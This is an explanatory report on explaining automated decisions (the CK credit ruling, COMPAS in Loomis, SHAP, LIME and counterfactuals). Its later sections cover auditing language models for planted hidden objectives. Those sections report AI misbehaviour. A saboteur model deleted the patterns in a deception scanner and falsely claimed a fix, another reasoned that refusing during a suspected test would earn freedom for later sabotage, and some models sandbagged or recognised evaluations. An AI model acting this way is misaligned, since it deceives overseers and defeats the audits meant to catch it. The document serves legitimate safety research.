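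That ruling became final, but the court that had to enforce it didn't know what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose, so it asked the EU's highest court, which ruled on 27 February 2025. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets CK understand which of her personal data it used and how.

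Sending CK the algorithm would not be enough, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A company cannot use the complexity of its calculation as an excuse. The information is meant to help people use their GDPR right to give their point of view and contest an automated decision, and CK can't contest a decision she doesn't understand. The nine parameters of the small network that checks whether a and b differ are a complete formula, yet few people could use them to argue that the network had got something wrong.

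The Court suggested one form of explanation that might be enough: telling the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. Dun & Bradstreet might say, for instance, that two more years at the same address would have lifted her score above the operator's limit. (The example is invented.)

Austrian law had generally denied people access to such information if disclosing it would endanger a trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. CK might therefore never see the full method, but the authority or court would see it and could compare it with the company's explanation.

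### Eric Loomis and the secret score

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a score from COMPAS, a program by the company Northpointe that estimates the risk of reoffending.

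A COMPAS report has three bars, each on a scale from one to ten, showing the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new offence and of a violent offence. Loomis scored as high risk on all three. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to consecutive terms of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in prison.

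Northpointe treats COMPAS as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the answers. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because he couldn't check whether the score was accurate. He also objected that the score described a group instead of him, and that it took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

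On secrecy, the court reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the sentencing judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, including one showing that police had arrested him 12 times. He could check those answers and argue that other facts made the score wrong.

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 on Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was denied parole after an evaluator answered one COMPAS question incorrectly. Rodríguez found the error but couldn't show how much it had raised his score, because the weights were secret.

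The secrecy affected the appeal. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin could not establish who was right, but it still held that using gender made the scores more accurate. It refused Northpointe's request to file a brief, over the dissent of Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who recorded this in her separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*.

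The ruling allows judges to consider COMPAS within limits. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every report with a COMPAS score has to carry five warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors.
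- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The program compares people with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The second warning has odd consequences. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failed supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases.

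From the warnings, a judge learns to be careful, but not whether a particular score is too high or too low. In Loomis's case, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that the trial judge had given the score "little or no weight". The judge had named it among his reasons at sentencing, but later said he would have passed the same sentence without it. The Wisconsin and European courts both accepted that a company may have secrets. In Europe, a judge has to look at the secret before deciding what the person may know, whereas in Wisconsin a judge could rely on the score without anyone in the courtroom having seen how it worked.

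### Was COMPAS complicated or only secret?

Like Burrell, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin separates secrecy from complexity. According to Doboszewski and Elder's summary, she argued in 2019 that COMPAS is a black box to people without access to it, but that its documentation suggests it isn't too complicated to understand. If Northpointe published the weights, a defence lawyer with a calculator might be able to check a client's score.

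Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested from outside how sophisticated a model the predictions required. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), they used records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, collected by the news organisation ProPublica, to predict who would be arrested again within two years. They fitted a simple weighted sum to most of the records, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with different splits of the data.

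| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.4% |
| Weighted sum of seven factors | 66.6% |
| Weighted sum of two factors, age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |

Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time, so none of the three is very accurate. Dressel and Farid wrote that COMPAS could use up to 137 pieces of information about a defendant. Its maker, by then called Equivant, replied that most of these were for assessing people's needs and that the risk score used only six, which would make COMPAS even simpler than its critics assumed.

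The comparison slightly favours the two-factor model, because that model was trained on defendants from the same county as those it was tested on, while COMPAS was built for use across the country. The comparison also can't show how COMPAS works inside, since two methods can be right equally often and still make different predictions about Loomis. But a court could have got predictions of this quality without a secret program.

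### Rudin's case for models people can read

Zednik separates attempts to solve the black-box problem, by analysing a finished model, from attempts to avoid it by building a model that doesn't become opaque. Rudin argued for avoiding it in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). One of her examples is a complete model for predicting arrest within two years, which a computer learned from the Broward County records:

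```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male:               predict arrest
else if age is 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences:   predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences:            predict arrest
else:                                          predict no arrest
```

Rudin reports that these four lines are about as accurate as COMPAS. They wouldn't necessarily have helped Loomis, because the third line applies to him if his 12 arrests count as prior offences. But he would have known which fact counted against him, and that correcting the figure to 11 would make no difference. A young man could see that the first line treats him differently from a woman of the same age, and challenge that in court.

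Rudin's argument has two main parts. The first is that accuracy often doesn't require a black box. She writes that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on data in a table with meaningful columns, such as age, income or number of convictions, once the data have been cleaned and prepared. When many models fit a set of data almost equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

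Suppose a lender uses a simple model to explain the decisions of a complex one. If the two models always agreed, the lender could use the simple one alone. But if they agree in only 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

Rudin therefore proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well. She also suggested a milder rule, under which anyone selling a black box would have to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. This would put the burden of proof on the seller, but it would conflict with a business that depends on keeping its model secret, since few courts would pay for a four-line model that anyone could copy.

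Her critics argue that people can rely on a model without understanding it. Durán and Jongsma, whom Doboszewski and Elder quote, hold that researchers may believe a system's results if it yields trustworthy results most of the time. Scientists already trust some instruments on this basis. Doboszewski and Elder accept this argument in the case of black hole images if other methods independently check the results, and they see little need for explainable models where such checks exist.

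But as with Horizon, a good average record doesn't show whether the result for a particular person is right. Nobody can check whether Loomis would have reoffended on probation, because he went to prison. He also had a legal interest in contesting the result, and a high success rate in other cases doesn't help him do that. The argument works better in medicine, where doctors can follow up with patients and count how often a diagnosis was right.

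Another limit is Rudin's own condition that the columns of the table mean something. A photograph reaches a model as millions of brightness values. A rule such as "if pixel 40,312 is darker than 0.3" would be short and precise but explain nothing, because the same pixel might show an ear in one picture and a wall in the next. Individual words have meanings, but a model that summarises a contract must also account for their order and context, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can do that.

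For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of their training pictures. When such a network labels a bird a sparrow, it can show which training picture contained a bird with a similar wing. This is more explanation than an ordinary network provides, but other layers still determine what counts as similar, and they are as hard to interpret as those in an ordinary network.

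A lender might also combine the two kinds of model. A language model could read an applicant's bank statements and fill in a form with entries such as monthly income and missed payments. A simple published rule could then turn the form into a decision. The reading step would stay opaque, but the applicant could check each entry against the statements. This works only if the facts relevant to the decision can be recorded on a form.

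### Three ways to explain a finished model

Many organisations already use complex models and want to explain them without replacing them. To do this, they use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has made its decision. Three common methods are easiest to compare on one small example.

Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant a risk score based on whether they moved house in the past year (A) and whether they missed a payment (B). The score is 0 with neither factor, 2 with A alone, 4 with B alone and 10 with both. The lender refuses anyone who scores 5 or more. An applicant with both factors is refused and wants to know why.

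**Shapley values.** In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way of dividing a team's earnings fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee adapted it in 2017 into SHAP, a popular method for explaining models, with factors in place of team members. The idea is to add the factors one at a time and record how much each one changes the score. Here the order matters, because A and B together add more than the sum of their separate effects:

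| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 2 − 0 = 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| B first, then A | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Average | 4 | 6 |

Averaging over both orders gives 4 points to A and 6 to B, which add up to the score of 10. The model adds 4 extra points when both factors are present, and the method splits these equally between A and B.

Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, two factors that always have the same effect get the same share, a factor that never changes anything gets 0, and if a score is the sum of two other scores, each factor's share is the sum of its shares of those two scores. With ten factors there are about 3.6 million orders, so software usually estimates the average or uses a shortcut for a particular kind of model.

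**Local approximation.** This method looks for a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the best-known version, LIME, in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's data.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give copies that resemble the real applicant more weight.
4. Fit a weighted sum to these scores, and present its weights as the explanation.

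The example has only four possible copies. If all of them count equally, the best-fitting sum is −1 + 4A + 6B, where A and B are 1 if the factor is present and 0 if not. It predicts scores of −1, 3, 5 and 9, each off by 1 from the true score. If the method ignores the copy with neither factor, because it is the least like the applicant, the best fit changes to −4 + 6A + 8B. That sum is exactly right for the other three copies but predicts −4 for an applicant with neither factor, whose true score is 0.

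A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly with the GDPR in mind. If the applicant hadn't moved house, her score would have been 4 and the lender would have accepted her. If she had moved but not missed a payment, her score would have been 2 and the lender would also have accepted her. Both explanations are true, and the lender can choose which one to give her.

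The Court of Justice's suggestion in CK's case comes closest to this method. The customer needs no mathematics to understand the explanation, and it can be exactly right about the model, because the company can test it by running the changed data through the model. But it doesn't describe how the model works. The two counterfactuals would be the same whether the score with both factors were 6 or 60.

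### When explanations disagree

The methods can give the applicant noticeably different answers, even though the model is tiny and everybody knows exactly what it does:

| Explanation | A: moved house | B: missed a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with someone who has neither factor | 4 | 6 |
| Shapley values, compared with someone who has moved house | 0 | 8 |
| Local approximation, all four copies equal | 4 | 6 |
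| Local approximation, without the copy that has neither factor | 6 | 8 |
| Counterfactual | Enough to change the decision | Enough to change the decision |

The second row uses a different baseline, which is the case the method compares the applicant with. A real model usually needs a value in every field, so the method can't leave a factor out and has to fill in another value, such as a typical customer's. If the typical customer has also moved house, the baseline score is 2, and the missed payment is the only difference between that customer and the applicant. B therefore receives all 8 points and A receives none.

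The applicant would then read that moving house contributed nothing to her score, yet the lender would have accepted her if she hadn't moved. The calculation is correct, but it explains why her score is higher than a typical customer's, while she probably wanted to know why the lender turned her down. If the explanation reports only the number 0, she can't tell that these are different questions.

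Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods of explaining real models' predictions and found that they often disagreed about which factors mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way of choosing and tended to pick a method they liked or knew well.

An approximation can also rely on a factor that the original model doesn't use. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them even after accounting for age and criminal record. Rudin objects that this doesn't show that COMPAS itself used race. If the score falls steeply with age at first and then levels off, a model that describes the effect of age too crudely will make errors, and race can partly correct them because the average ages of black and white defendants differ. ProPublica also found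 that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. That finding doesn't depend on the simple model, since it comes from counting errors, but Northpointe disputed that analysis as well.

Someone can deliberately build a model that misleads explanation methods. LIME and SHAP both test a model on altered copies of real people's records, and many of these copies combine traits that no real person would have. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) exploited this with a model that learned to tell real records from altered copies. The model used race to decide on real records but used an irrelevant factor, which the researchers had added to the data, for the copies.

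They tried this on the Broward County records, among others. Most of the explanations gave the irrelevant factor as the reason, although every decision about a real defendant depended on race. The trick worked more reliably against LIME than against SHAP. A regulator who saw only these explanations would have passed the model, but comparing its decisions about real black and white defendants would have revealed the difference at once.

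Such an explanation fails the Court of Justice's standard. The judgment requires a company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", as quoted by datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog. An explanation meets that requirement only if it is faithful, and CK couldn't have told whether one was faithful by reading it. The authority or court that sees a company's protected information is in a better position to check.

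### Do people understand the explanations?

Even a faithful explanation is useless to someone who can't follow it, and researchers have rarely checked whether people can. A team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. According to Bug.hr's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, a Croatian news report, only 253 mentioned evaluation by people, and 126, or 0.7%, supported their claims with tests on people. The team had expected 30 to 40%.

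A survey of this size could easily miss papers that describe their experiments in unusual words. But even if it had missed nine out of ten, the share would be only about 7%. Many of the papers instead relied on loose criteria, such as whether an explanation was in natural language.

Showing people how a model works doesn't always help them notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Some saw a simple model with all its weights, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the weights were better at working out what the model would predict, but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake about an unusual flat, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

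The result is awkward for Rudin as well as for the makers of post-hoc explanations, because the model was already as readable as she recommends. It doesn't undermine her main point, since the participants had little at stake and a few minutes to look, whereas Loomis had a lawyer and a strong reason to study the model closely. But it suggests that the judge in his case might have missed an error even if the weights had been visible.

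### Which explanation duties apply in the EU

CK's right comes from the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. The right covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself such a decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. The right can therefore apply to a credit agency's score even when another company, such as the phone operator in CK's case, makes the final decision. It may not apply if a bank employee seriously weighs the score along with other evidence.

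The EU's AI Act of 2024 fills part of that gap. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide agentliability-eu wrote before lawmakers amended the Act, explains that Article 86 applies even if a person made the final decision with the AI system's help. Article 86 covers systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except those that help run critical infrastructure. The European leasing federation Leaseurope notes that the list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect fraud.

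| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | Fully automated | Based on a listed AI system's output, even with a person involved |
| Who must explain | Whoever controls the data processing, such as a credit agency | Whoever uses the AI system, such as a lender |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

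The date Article 86 takes effect is less clear. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delays most duties for the listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth. The legal news service Mondaq adds that duties the amendments don't specifically address keep their dates. On this reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

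A lender could still object on two grounds. First, the rule that makes a listed system "high-risk" is in section 1 of the third chapter, which is covered by the delay, so the lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. Second, the Act has a grace period for older systems. The European Union clarified in 2026 that if one unit of a system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, further units of the same design can stay in use without additional obligations until the design changes significantly. A lender with an old scoring system might claim that the grace period also exempts it from Article 86. No court has settled either point.

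For now, a person in CK's position has a firmer claim under the GDPR. National laws under the revised Consumer Credit Directive begin to apply on 20 November 2026. From then, if a lender assesses a loan applicant's creditworthiness automatically, the applicant can also ask for a clear explanation of the assessment and have a person review it.

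## A planted hidden objective: auditing with and without access to the model's internals

Someone auditing a language model before its release may have to find a fault that nobody has noticed and that the model has learned to hide, whereas a court checking the explanation of a credit score knows which decision to examine. Researchers test whether auditors can find such faults by planting one and asking other people to look for it.

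Marks and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known of these auditing games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

### The aim and how the teams found it

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores only approximate what people want, so a model can learn to pursue high scores even when this makes its answers worse for the user. Marks and colleagues planted an objective of this kind in a model and then trained the model not to reveal it.

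The hidden objective showed up as dozens of odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which reuses the game, mentions that the model put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. Auditors had to name the single motive behind all of these habits, which seemed to have little to do with one another.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that teams identified the aim by inspecting the features that sparse autoencoders found in the model. Anthropic explains that such tools worked in its earlier experiments by helping auditors trace the habits to the training data. For example, an auditor might find a feature that is active when the model adds chocolate, then look for training passages that also activate it.

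### What three teams out of four can show

If the four teams were a random sample of possible audit teams, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate between about 20% and 99%. More teams would narrow that range, but only for this model and this hidden objective.

People who know the hidden objective can't repeat the audit, so researchers turned to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as necessary. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. In one run, the agent used the interpretability tools and found signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking the model questions.

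The agent found the hidden aim in 13% of its attempts, and it tended to get stuck on its first ideas. When Anthropic pooled the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may be too high because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents.

Access to the training data made a large difference. In the 2026 version of the game, auditors who had interpretability tools but no training data won less than 3% of the time. The original result therefore doesn't show that an auditor can read a hidden aim from parameters and activations alone. In a real case, the training passages that produced the hidden aim might be extremely rare, or there might be no particular passages to find.

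Anthropic then tried a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text:

1. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. Another copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training adjusts both copies until the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

The second copy can succeed only if the description contains useful information. Auditors with this tool won 12–15% of the time without any training data. The descriptions can be wrong, because training favours accurate rebuilding over truth. One description mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text the model was processing. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods.

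### What each kind of access makes possible

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compare the methods auditors can use with different kinds of access. Besides black-box and white-box access, they distinguish "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation, source code and the results of the developer's own tests.

| Access | What an auditor can do | What this can establish |
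|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Run test questions and search for prompts that cause failures | That a fault exists, and how often it appears on similar prompts |
| Parameters and activations | Also study features, alter activations, search for failures more efficiently and train a copy further | What inside the model contributes to a fault, and whether it has abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal |
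| Training data and documentation | Trace a fault to its source and review the developer's methods | Where a fault probably came from, and whether the developer did what it promised |

Access to a model's parameters makes the search for failures more efficient because the auditor can reuse the calculations from training. The auditor keeps the parameters fixed and calculates how to change the prompt to make a harmful answer more likely. An auditor who can see only the outputs has to try prompts and see what happens.

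An auditor who has every document but no access to the model can't test it, so documentation is not simply a further step beyond parameters.

Casper and colleagues object to auditing a system only by its outputs for several reasons besides the number of possible prompts. One reason is that a tester can't study the system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, the tester may not be able to tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. The difference matters if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter. Another reason is that a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the fault.

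Many companies fear their models' parameters will leak. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on a system that prevents them from copying the parameters. They also want auditors to state what access they had, since finding no problems is weaker evidence if the auditor could only send prompts.

Their table of methods lists what each kind of access permits, but not how often the methods succeed. Researchers have since measured this, and the results are less favourable to internal access than the paper's title suggests.

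### The case for testing behaviour

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access. The same black-box test works on models of any design, and other people can easily repeat it. It also measures the behaviour of the actual system, including its filters, and doesn't depend on interpretability tools, which may miss part of what a model does.

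*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing game at Anthropic. The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A human auditor then read the agent's reports and some of the conversations, and correctly identified which of the five were saboteurs within two hours.

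In one conversation, the agent asked a model to repair a crashed program that scanned AI outputs for signs of deception. The model deleted the patterns the program searched for, then reported that it had fixed the problem. Recognizing this as misbehavior did not require looking at the model's activations.

The human was essential because the agent's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but this evidence got lost among thousands of other conversations. The test was also fairly easy, since Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour from auditors or to notice when they were being tested.

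Auditors did much worse when the people who trained the models tried to fool them. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained some models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. Sandbagging could lead a developer to release a dangerous model because it seemed incapable. Another team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers among five models. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models, so it classified only one model correctly, while calling all five honest would have classified three correctly.

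The failure extended beyond black-box methods, because the auditors could also use probes, small classifiers that check activations for signs of deception. The probes worked better than reading transcripts, but they gave false positives on harmless quirks that the people who planted the objective had also added, such as a habit of using double negatives.

In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models further. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The auditors ended with two correct answers out of five. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do could still use this training without deciding whether the model was sandbagging.

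### Comparing the methods on 56 models

A game with one or five models can't show which tools generally help, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and inventing citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, they made four models by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

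An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues a piece of text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
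| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The auditor writes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion, user sampling and prefilling are all black-box methods. The figures are for versions in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts. Without the helper, the methods did no better than ordinary chat. All three require more control than a company's chat window offers, so an auditor restricted to that window could not have matched these results.

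User sampling, which makes a model write the user's messages, worked well on models that gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. These models wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one of these models and 14 of 16 on another, and no tool that used the model's internals helped.

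The benefit of internal tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. Some models learned a behaviour from documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. On the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points.

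Extra information can mislead an investigator and lower the success rate. Models steered toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated them. In other cases, the agent failed to use good evidence. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. Its autoencoder features pointed to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code.

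*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found another reason internal tools can fall short. The models it studied kept a secret, such as a word they must not reveal. When asked for the secret directly, a model could refuse without using it, leaving no trace of it in its activations. Internal methods still beat simply reading prompts and answers, but in some settings they did worse than the best black-box methods.

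These results suggest that more access doesn't automatically produce a better audit. They don't show that internal access is worthless, because an auditor with white-box access can also use every black-box method. The agent was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable investigator might ignore false leads. A developer that can't give its auditors everything at once might reasonably start with unrestricted prompting and plenty of computing time.

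### Does a planted fault resemble a real one?

Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted fault a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. A planted fault can leave traces that an accidental one would not. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting a fault through narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, so their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults developed more gradually.

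*The Model Organism Lottery* used different training methods to plant the same harmless quirks in models. Even when models showed a quirk equally strongly, how well a tool could read it from their activations varied substantially with the training method. An interpretability tool's score therefore depends partly on how the test model was trained.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested a more realistic kind of fault by training models to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, treating young patients aggressively or giving Asian patients low doses. An AI auditor examined 163 of these models, and a judge scored its conclusions from 1 to 5. All three internal tools helped the auditor with the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered its average score on the age bias by 0.21.

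Without internal tools, the auditor did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. Wang and colleagues had trained the models only to choose biased answers, not to hide their reasons. A model that never mentioned the patient's race would be harder to catch by reading its reasoning, although an auditor could still change the race in a question and compare the answers.

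Some planted faults may also be too weak for a fair test. If a model hardly ever shows a behaviour, an auditor who misses it isn't necessarily using a flawed method. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. Only seven met them, by showing their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the ordinary model Qwen3-14B did.

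No one yet knows how far any of these results apply to faults that arise on their own. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes this point about the benefits of interpretability tools, and the point applies equally to the high scores of black-box tools.

### Models that recognise tests

One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models was told to release another AI model without permission. In its reasoning, it considered whether the order was a test. If so, refusing would make it look trustworthy and might win it more freedom for real sabotage later. The model then refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

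That model wrote its reasoning down, but a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test was rated as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

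The study measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or change their behaviour. Some evidence of unprompted recognition comes from activations. When Anthropic applied natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, to a test of destructive actions in coding, the descriptions showed signs of test recognition 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a widely used set of programming problems and under 1% on real conversations. That last figure makes it less likely that the tool reports these signs whatever the input.

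Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. It also cites research showing that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the activations linked to test recognition.

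A small calculation shows why auditors worry. Suppose a model misbehaves in one scenario in ten when it takes the scenario to be real. If it never recognises a test, its chance of getting through 100 tests without misbehaving is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Now suppose it recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in only one test in a hundred, and its chance of a clean record is 0.99^100, or 37%. The clean record has gone from strong evidence to weak evidence, although the model behaves no better with real users. (The numbers are invented.)

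*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

More realistic behavioural tests can reduce the problem, and internal access offers another approach. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An auditor who can only read outputs can't make this adjustment. This result is a stronger argument for internal access than the success rates in AuditBench, where the planted behaviours mostly didn't depend on whether the model recognised an audit.

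### How developers use internal evidence

Developers publish the results of their own tests in system cards, documents that accompany new models. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a source of evidence gathered both with and without access to a model's internals. The card reports that the share of tests in which the model openly mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Li and colleagues also cite it, among other works, for changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations.

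Anthropic has since used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the autoencoders' descriptions suggested that it was internally considering how to avoid detection. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the autoencoders helped researchers find the training data responsible.

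In these cases Anthropic examined its own models. Outsiders have to rely on the company's selection of results, unless they get similar access.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside experts work inside their companies as "embedded evaluators". The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the arrangement is voluntary and that standards for access, reporting and funding are not yet settled.

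Anthropic announced the first detailed terms on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The last restriction could matter for an audit of the model's internals, because activations are hard to interpret without knowing how the layers fit together. METR might still be able to use tools that Anthropic's researchers have built.

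Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish its review.

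The companies also choose who evaluates them. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

### Illinois's audit law

Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The requirement is part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as going significantly further than the laws of California and New York.

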